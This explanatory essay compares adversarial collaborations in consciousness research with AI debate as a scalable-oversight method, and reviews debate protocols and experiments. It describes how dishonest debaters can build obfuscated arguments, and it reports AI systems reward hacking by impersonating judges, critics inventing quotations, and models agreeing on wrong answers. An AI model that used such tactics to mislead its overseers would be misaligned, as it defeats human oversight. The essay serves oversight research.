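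| Which areas synchronize? | Predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back. They found only brief synchrony. | Predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas. The planned measure did not find it, but a second measure did. |

Equipment failure is an unlikely explanation for the missing second burst, because the same analysis detected the predicted pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The support for workspace theory in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the team adopted the second measure after the planned one had supported neither theory. Integrated information theory's success in predicting lasting activity gives only a small likelihood ratio in its favour, because most theories would predict that parts of the visual system stay active while a person is looking at something.

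### Did anyone change their mind?

The dispute became more heated after the team presented its first results in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that news reports had presented it as a leading theory that had passed a test, although the experiment had not tested its central claims. Ferrante and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, because the mathematical core is hard to test. They note that theorists could change the location and keep the core, which makes the claims about location part of what Lakatos called a theory's protective belt.

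Proponents of integrated information theory concluded that the results supported their overall claim about the back of the brain, but conceded that the prediction about synchrony had failed. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), workspace theorists published their own reading, and the consortium declined to give a verdict. The one clear concession concerned a different question. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he admitted he lost.

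Other adversarial collaborations have ended in agreement. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, with Edwin Locke as mediator, investigated why Erez, but not Latham, had found that people work harder towards goals they helped to set. They found that Latham had given people reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had simply announced hers. In 2023 Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, again with Mellers's help, resolved a conflict over whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. They found that it levels off only among the least happy people, and explained why each man had missed part of the pattern. But Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted their results differently when their collaboration ended in 2001.

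In the two successful collaborations, the opponents could reconcile their conflicting findings without either side giving up a theory. The Cogitate proponents had much more to lose because their theories were at stake. Four cases cannot establish a rule, especially since collaborations that break down may never produce a paper, but they suggest that opponents agree more readily on why their results differ than on whose theory is right.

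That is still useful to everyone else. A student choosing which theory of consciousness to work on can now see what each side predicted and which predictions failed, without having to trust either side's account. The proponents evidently find the method worthwhile too. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, and its authors include supporters of both.

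## How debate between AI systems is designed to expose errors

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't check unaided. A person who would miss a mistake in a long report may recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

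### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

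Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

The judge never hears most facts about Bali, such as how good the beaches are, because each debater chooses the most damaging reply available. The debate can be short because it covers only one of the many possible sequences of arguments. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

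The proposal rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, and training should make both debaters honest. Irving and colleagues hope that training settles there, with neither debater able to do better by changing only its own strategy. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

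Irving and colleagues are uneasy that training a system to win arguments could amount to training it to deceive. They rely on the opponent to expose any deception, so one debater's gain must be the other's loss. If the judge rewarded both for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent lie.

### How ten exchanges can replace 1,024 checks

Suppose an account opened with £500, and Alice says it contained £7,316 after 1,024 transactions. Bob says this is wrong. The judge has the list of transactions but no time to add them up.

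Alice first gives the balance after 512 transactions as £3,904. If Bob accepts that figure, he is claiming that her mistake is in the second half of the transactions, and if he rejects it, that the mistake is in the first. If he accepts it, Alice next gives the balance after 768 transactions, and Bob again chooses a half. Each exchange halves the disputed stretch, from 1,024 transactions to 512, then 256, and so on, until one transaction is left after ten exchanges. The judge then has only one sum to check. If Alice has claimed, for example, that £4,410 minus a payment of £60 leaves £4,450, the judge can see that she is wrong, and Bob wins.

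If Alice's total is wrong, checking one transaction is enough to expose the error. The opening balance is right and the final one is wrong, so each time Alice divides the list, exactly one half starts with a correct balance and ends with an incorrect one. An honest Bob always chooses that half, so the last transaction also starts right and ends wrong. If Alice's total is correct and she states every balance truthfully, the last transaction will add up whichever halves a dishonest Bob chooses. Doubling the length of the list adds only one exchange, so a million transactions would take twenty.

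This method doesn't work when chance is involved. If Alice reports 1,024 coin tosses that all came up heads, Bob can challenge any one of them, but a single toss coming up heads is plausible.

### What debate could decide with perfect players

Irving and colleagues worked out how difficult a question could be and still be settled by debate. They used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, and replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. Such a program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. If it grows as the square, a question ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to judge, which is often manageable. If the time doubled with every extra symbol, even fairly short questions would take too long to judge.

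| Procedure | Questions it can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | Those the judge can answer directly | P |
| One adviser proposes a solution | Those where the judge can check a solution, as with a completed sudoku | NP |
| Two debaters take turns, for a polynomial number of turns | Those a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

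PSPACE includes some extremely hard problems, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, or counting all the primes below a number hundreds of digits long. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which debate with optimal play gives the right answer. The proof uses the fact that every such question can be turned into a game. The answer is yes if Alice has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on, until a simple check comes out "yes"; otherwise it is no. The debaters play the game and the judge does the check.

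In optimal play, both debaters always make the best possible statement, but finding that statement might require examining more continuations than any real computer could. In the account example, Bob needs to know the correct balance at every point where Alice divides the list. The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, while people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

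The judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must inspect. Suppose Alice writes out the result of each step in a computation of about a million simple logical steps, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that step, one for its result and two for its inputs, for a total of 23. This analysis also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

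### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the game with physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers found remedies for most of them. For instance, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the opponent can question a copy of the system saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so its answer can't be tailored to it. Barnes and Christiano call this check cross-examination, and scientists cannot run it on one another.

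An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. Both may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can't tell the judge which step is wrong. One group of researchers looked for a remedy and did not find one.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. To support her claim, she divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,024 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false, because the number has two prime factors and only one is smaller than the square root. Bob knows that one statement is false but not which one, so he has to guess at every exchange of the halving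 game and reaches the false statement only one time in 1,024.

A dishonest Bob can exploit the same difficulty. When Alice gives a long, sound argument, he can say that it contains a mistake he can't find. Whichever debater is lying, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost any step they look at is correct. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could learn to distrust the RSA-2048 argument, because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. They saw no similar clue in the physics arguments.

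They also give a method for producing obfuscated arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". One of these must be false. If A is true, the conditional is false because F is false. If A is false, the conditional counts as true in logic, so only A is false. The debater can then defend each of the two statements in the same way, with a new A for each. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and only one of them is false.

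Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the honest debater could verify within that limit. The class of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with some random checking allowed. They expected this to matter in practice, because experts are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson line by line. A physicist may trust an approach because it has worked on many similar problems, and the halving game can't test that kind of experience.

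### Writing out the whole argument

One response, introduced in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write down every step in a form that a person could check. Bob reads all the steps and points to one, and the judge checks only that one. Alice could not use her argument about RSA-2048 in this version, because she would have to go through about 10³⁰⁸ candidates one at a time.

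In one example, a researcher wants a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice searches the literature, explains why she includes or rejects each study, and runs the statistics. Competent people can disagree about whether a study is clearly flawed, so Alice estimates what share of human raters would say it is. If she says three-quarters and her opponent, Bob, challenges that estimate, raters examine that one study. Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

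The procedure is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, however much computing power a dishonest opponent has. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, as long as small shifts in people's opinions can't add up to a different conclusion. When those opinions vary, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result moves that rate closer to 100%. For steps that involve chance, each debater supplies a random number and the protocol combines them, so a debater can't make up a favourable outcome. The theorem about varying opinions has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

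The drawback is that debate can no longer settle a question whose full argument is too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgement as the standard of correctness, and leave open what happens if people are wrong about some of the steps.

### Giving each part a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full. In its protocol, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part until a person can judge what remains. Alice earns more the more wrong Bob was, but she loses if she gets the direction wrong.

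Suppose Alice again says RSA-2048 is prime, and divides the candidate factors into ten ranges. Bob doesn't know where the factor is, so he gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. In a simplified version, the judge checks whichever range Alice picks. Alice says 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, but one time in ten the range contains the factor and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has also said that one of the ranges must contain a factor, so his estimates contradict her claim.

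A dishonest Bob could use this tactic against a sound argument. If Alice presents a correct proof with 100 steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being wrong. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting it, but together the estimates imply that her true conclusion is false.

The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. The number ρ (rho) measures an argument's stability. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. The table gives ρ for three arguments; the first two are arguments that most studies support some claim.

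| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies support the claim | 10 of the 40 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| A proof needs all of its 100 steps | 1 of the 100 | 100 |

An honest Alice can win against any Bob if her argument is stable and she knows whether each part is true. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob with comparable computing power can stop her from benefiting, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. The protocol will therefore reject some true conclusions because the arguments for them are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims based on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

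The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. Bob's best strategy also depends on how Alice plays, so he has to keep adapting to her during training. The theory also requires Alice to divide each claim into only a few parts, since Bob's workload grows exponentially with the number of parts.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three other researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and they are coauthors on the July 2026 revision.

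### Choosing a part at random

Li and Xun then worked with Chen and Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Bob can show this, and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

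Suppose Alice says that most studies support a claim, citing 40 of 60, when in fact at most 30 do. She must have misdescribed at least 10 of the 40, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false statement. If she had cited 50 of 99, a single misdescribed study could make her conclusion false. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he would object to the argument itself rather than to a particular study.

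If ρ is 4 and Alice divides her claim three times, one debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. Running the debate 200 times raises this minimum to about 96%. If each division produced 60 parts, an exhaustive check would cover 60³, or 216,000, basic claims. Bob must understand how the conclusion depends on the parts but needn't know which part is false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the error.

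This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it applies to every question individually, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice must still have a stable argument and know whether each part is true. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for judgements. With d divisions, Bob and the judge must between them examine about ρᵈ basic claims. This limit holds for each particular argument, so the protocol is "instance-optimal". Examining fewer claims in fragile arguments would require a further assumption about how people judge.

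### How this differs from debate between scientists

In the game, the question and the answers stay fixed, whereas scientists often settle a dispute by revising them. Latham and Erez discovered that they had got different results because only one of them gave people reasons for their goals. An AI debater could give that explanation as its opening answer, but a debater that thought of it halfway through would lose by adopting it, just as Alice would lose by switching to Hawaii. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a related unsolved problem, which is how the judge should choose between two wrong answers so as to push the system towards a right one. Developers could bring the game closer to scientific practice by letting debaters start again with new answers.

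The judge also has to decide when the debate ends, because training needs a winner. Scientists can leave a question open, as astronomers did for decades with Mercury's unexplained orbit. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater who successfully argues that the question can't be settled in the available turns. Debaters might then learn to argue that nothing can be known, and it would be hard to tell when they were right. The need to pick a winner weakens the analogy with scientific debate a good deal for open research questions, where the decisive evidence may not exist yet. It matters much less for manuscript review, where an editor also has to decide soon.

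The most damaging difference from scientific debate is that, in most experiments, the debaters can't gather new evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they argue about detective stories and may not go beyond the facts in the story. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), nobody may run code, search the web or use a calculator. Under such rules, Wood and his hosts could have argued indefinitely about the sensitivity of their eyes, because nobody could have removed the prism.

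It is also the easiest difference to remove. The theory of doubly-efficient debate already allows search results and sensor readings to serve as evidence. Each debater could predict the result of a test, such as rerunning an analysis without the outliers, and the judge could have the test run. An experiment might even counter an obfuscated argument, because someone who swings a real ball on a string can see that a conclusion is false without finding the faulty step. But somebody the judge trusts would have to run the test or be able to check its result. As Irving and colleagues point out, two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin.

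Experimenters often assign the sides as well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater a statement to defend and forbids it to concede. Assigning sides helps test whether the truth has an advantage, but the original proposal doesn't require it. When scientists choose their own sides, a competent scientist's support for a view is some evidence for it, and an opponent's concession is stronger evidence. A judge gets neither kind of evidence from assigned debaters. Developers can restore both by letting the debaters choose, but two debaters who share a mistake will then choose the same wrong answer and have nothing to debate.

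Finally, the game has only two players, while any scientist can join a dispute. Irving and colleagues considered using a new pair of debaters for each exchange, so that no debater would have to defend an earlier speaker's lie. But the judge would then have to assess each statement during the debate, which is harder than picking an overall winner.

Adding debaters can also change the incentives. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a model in which AI systems answer a two-way question one after another. Each system's main goal is to be chosen by the judge, and those on the winning side have equal chances of being chosen. If they also have a slight preference for the judge to be wrong, and the truth is slightly easier to defend, they all tell the truth when their number is even and all lie when it is odd. An even number allows a tie, which is resolved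 in favour of the truth, but an odd number does not, so the slight preference for error decides the outcome. The model is too simple to predict how real systems would behave, but it is a good reason not to assume that a third debater would make the other two more honest.

In science, a third party who notices a mistake that both sides have missed can publish a correction, but the judge of an AI debate depends on what the two debaters choose to mention. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters so that neither can win just by being more capable, but two copies of one model may well overlook the same things.

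## What experiments on AI debate have found

To test whether debate leads judges to the truth, researchers need questions whose answers they already know and a judge who knows less or is less capable than the debaters. In some experiments the judge has not read a story that the debaters can read, and in others the judge is a layperson or a less capable model. After the debate the judge picks an answer, and the researchers compare the judge's accuracy with that of judges who had no help. Most also compare it with accuracy under consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can usually question it.

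### How often the consultant is wrong

In most of the early experiments, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend and made it the wrong one half the time. This choice greatly affects how consultancy compares with debate. Suppose judges accept 90% of a consultant's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that judges of debates are right 80% of the time. Judges who hear a consultant would then be right 75% of the time if the consultant defended the right answer half the time, and 87% of the time if it did so in 90% of cases. The 80% for debate need not change, because the judge of a debate always hears both answers defended.

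| Share of the consultant's answers that are right | Judge with a consultant | Judge who always agrees with the consultant | Judge with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 82.5% | 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% | 80% |

Debate does better in the top row and worse in the other two, although the judges behave the same way in all three. The bottom row applies to an editor whose AI reviewer is right 90% of the time, and that editor would do best to simply believe the reviewer.

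Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time makes more sense as a stress test, because it shows what would happen if a persuasive system became untrustworthy. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) criticize its use as a benchmark and propose measuring how strongly a procedure rewards telling the truth over deceiving. Other researchers use open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

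### Early experiments with hidden stories

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people difficult questions about long stories that they had not read in full. Other people who knew the stories wrote arguments for the right answer and for a wrong one. Reading these arguments did not significantly improve accuracy, and a second round of argument did not help either.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people hold longer debates before judges who could not see the story. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for the correct answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in these consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote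 what the other side leaves out. But debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Debate has helped judges more when the AI debaters were better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model read a story and debate a question about it. As *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* explains, one copy defended the correct answer and the other defended the most convincing wrong one. Human judges who had not read the story were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. More capable consultants, which argue for one answer without an opponent, made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often and half of their answers were wrong.

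A debate about a hidden story can help just by showing the judge the right passage. Elasky and Nakasako, who later ran their own experiments, pointed out in February 2026 that this advantage disappears when the judge can read the whole text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weak AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. It consistently beat a judge who answered alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

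### When a criticism helps a weak judge

In peer review, the editor can usually read the manuscript that a reviewer criticizes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of a model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and explained why. A weaker model that could see the problem and the solution then judged the solution. For comparison, other judges heard arguments only from the proposer, which defended its own solution.

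The judges are scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions with how well it identifies incorrect ones. A perfect judge scores 1. Debate raised the score by 0.14 to 0.16 in three pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in two. The table includes the mathematics problems that *When does debate help a weak judge?* added in June 2026. Each row names the debater and then the judge. The gpt-oss models come from OpenAI and the Qwen models from Alibaba.

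| Task and models | Solution only | With proposer's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic: Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
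| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, every judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution. With the gpt-oss models, debate beat consultancy by six points in mathematics, but a judge who saw only the solution did as well as one who saw the debate, so debate only undid the harm of a one-sided defence. The results in the first three rows are more impressive, because debate beat both alternatives by a wide margin.

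Where debate helped in the original study, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than the replies that followed.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Two of their cases show the difference checking makes.

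One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching structure, with n points and subtree sizes that add up to a given number, s. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic was added, it pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, and gave the example of three points with s = 3. The root's subtree contains all three points and the other two subtrees contain at least one each, so the total can't be below five. The judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program.

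In the other case, a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic correctly reported this. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly gave the program a special rule for zero, and confidently dismissed the objection.

A review of transcripts found the same contrast more generally. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts on code after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, apparently because it relied on a critic's report instead of looking at the program.

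Commenters on the team's forum post raised several objections. One, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments, thought that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly, because it penalizes a judge who nearly always gives the same verdict. For example, a judge who accepted every one of Claude Opus 4.6's logic solutions would have an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The team replied that, measured by plain accuracy, debate beat consultancy by about 11 percentage points in both logic pairings and by 7.6 with the larger Qwen models on code. These gains are smaller than the headline figures but still substantial, and very unlikely to be due to chance.

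The same commenter also said the method was less a debate than a "scaffolded grader", because the critic could agree with the proposer and neither had to defend a falsehood. The team agreed that the method was not adversarial. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether debate would expose a system that was trying to deceive. This limitation matters less for reviewing manuscripts, where a critic should be free to say that a paper is sound.

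Another commenter noted that the debater and the judge always came from the same family of models, so they might share blind spots. The team agreed that this was likely and planned to test it. Their judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, although such questions are probably harder for everyone. In the June version, the team suspects that judges were often "just rubber stamping" a better-informed critic, despite instructions to verify. That seems hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking in the transcripts, but a judge can carry out a calculation and still be led by the critic in choosing what to calculate.

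### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael's judges had no strong opinion about the stories before the debates, but scientists usually have one about a disputed claim in their field. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. They heard either one AI adviser or two on opposite sides, and assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles.

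People judged the COVID-19 claims correctly about ten percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy. The improvement was largest for people with mainstream views, at about 15 points. Sceptics who had misjudged a claim also moved towards the accurate answer, but only by about 5 points. The team also tested AI judges on claims about climate change.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes an experiment closer to a debate about research. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who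 thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also get a question about American policy towards them wrong.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, while with a consultant it went from 51% to 49%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but those judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy would probably have risen even if they had just guessed again. With about 90 judges, 58% is also not clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger when the results include a second group, who read debates before discussing them with one another. Together, the two groups were right 61% of the time after the debates. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the total. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, while letting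 people discuss the question added nothing.

AI judges benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72% to 48%. When a judge already knows most of the answers, a debate can correct few wrong answers and could overturn more right ones. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the debates in panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs.

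A judge may also have an opinion about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always. Each person questioned the model, GPT-3.5, before answering four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answers were right for three of the four. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers.

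People who read both arguments ended with 73% accuracy, and the others with 69%. The planned analysis found no significant benefit from the arguments, and someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%. Reading both sides made people less likely to follow the model, which helped them when it was wrong. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

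This is the difficulty in the middle row of the first table. If a system is usually right, a procedure that makes people doubt it must help them doubt it when it is wrong, or they would do better without the procedure. An experiment that assigns wrong answers half the time can't show whether a procedure meets this standard.

### Letting the two sides agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares standard debate with a procedure that lets debaters change their answers. Two different models answered difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, and the team kept 620 questions on which exactly one model was right. In the debate condition, both models defended their original answers for five turns. In disagreement resolution, each model looked for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depended,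 and then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. They stopped once they agreed. A much weaker model then read the exchange and gave a final answer.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate of the two models, without any discussion | 64.6% |

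Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average, and did better in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets. But one of the two original answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Hearing the models debate gave these judges nothing they could not have got from a list of the two answers. They did better when the models never replied to each other. Even disagreement resolution did worse than always trusting the model with the better record, assuming the judge knew which one that was.

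The judge also had almost no effect on the result. When the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. It nearly always did so even when they agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on wrong answers so often that the judges were right less than 40% of the time. More capable judges did about three points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith.

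The procedure resembles an adversarial collaboration without the experiment. Latham and Erez agreed because they had identified a difference between their methods and could test whether it mattered. Two models that only exchange arguments may agree because one has found the other's mistake, or because one changes its answer easily. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, and more than a third of all its decisions were changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

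### Training debaters to win

All of these AI debates used models as their developers had released them, although the original proposal was to train models by debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about long texts in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training models to persuade a judge without an opponent had no such effect, so the opponent seems to have mattered.

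*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. A model was trained to solve mathematics problems, with rewards based on the approval of a weaker judge that had no answer key. Without a critic, the judge approved a growing share of the model's solutions while their accuracy fell. By late in training, nearly every solution contained text in which the model impersonated the judge or an opponent. Adding a critic prevented this. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

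When the model had a critic, its accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters more than the two-point difference because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training a model that was getting worse.

The researchers told the critic in most runs to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge ruled against a solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded that one was right. When the researchers did not limit its length, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic also invented quotations when it faced a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, so replies can help when critics have learned to bluff, even though they did not help in Elasky's experiments.

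### Disputes without an answer key

None of these experiments used a question scientists still disagreed about. The COVID-19 claims and the ten technologies come closest, but the researchers knew which side was right and the human judges were mostly laypeople. How far the results apply to a real dispute depends on what the parties disagree about.

The experiments with hidden stories are a fair model of a dispute over what a paper or dataset contains. An editor who has not read a 200-page supplement is much like a judge who has not read the story. One debater can quote a passage that the other left out, and the editor can look it up. The experiments on code suggest that a critic can also help by supplying a counterexample or an analysis to rerun, as long as someone checks it.

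We have much less reason to expect a debate to settle what a set of results means. Supporters of the two theories of consciousness had the same recordings but disagreed about which failed predictions mattered, and no passage or test input would have settled that disagreement. An expert judge may also gain less from a debate than a layperson would, since Elasky's results suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors.

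Even a valid criticism may not settle whether the conclusion is wrong. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, so exposing a bad step did not show that the answer was wrong. The classification of finite simple groups was likewise a true theorem with a faulty proof. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will be able to point out a confound in an experiment or an unstated causal assumption in a research proposal, but they have not tested this.

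Researchers could test debate on real research claims by having two models argue over whether a published finding will replicate, before the result is known. A judge could give a probability before and after reading the debate. Once the replication was finished, the researchers could score both forecasts, along with forecasts from the models themselves and from judges who had read a single critique. The models could not have learned the result in training, because it would not have existed yet.

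## Arguments between an AI system and a person

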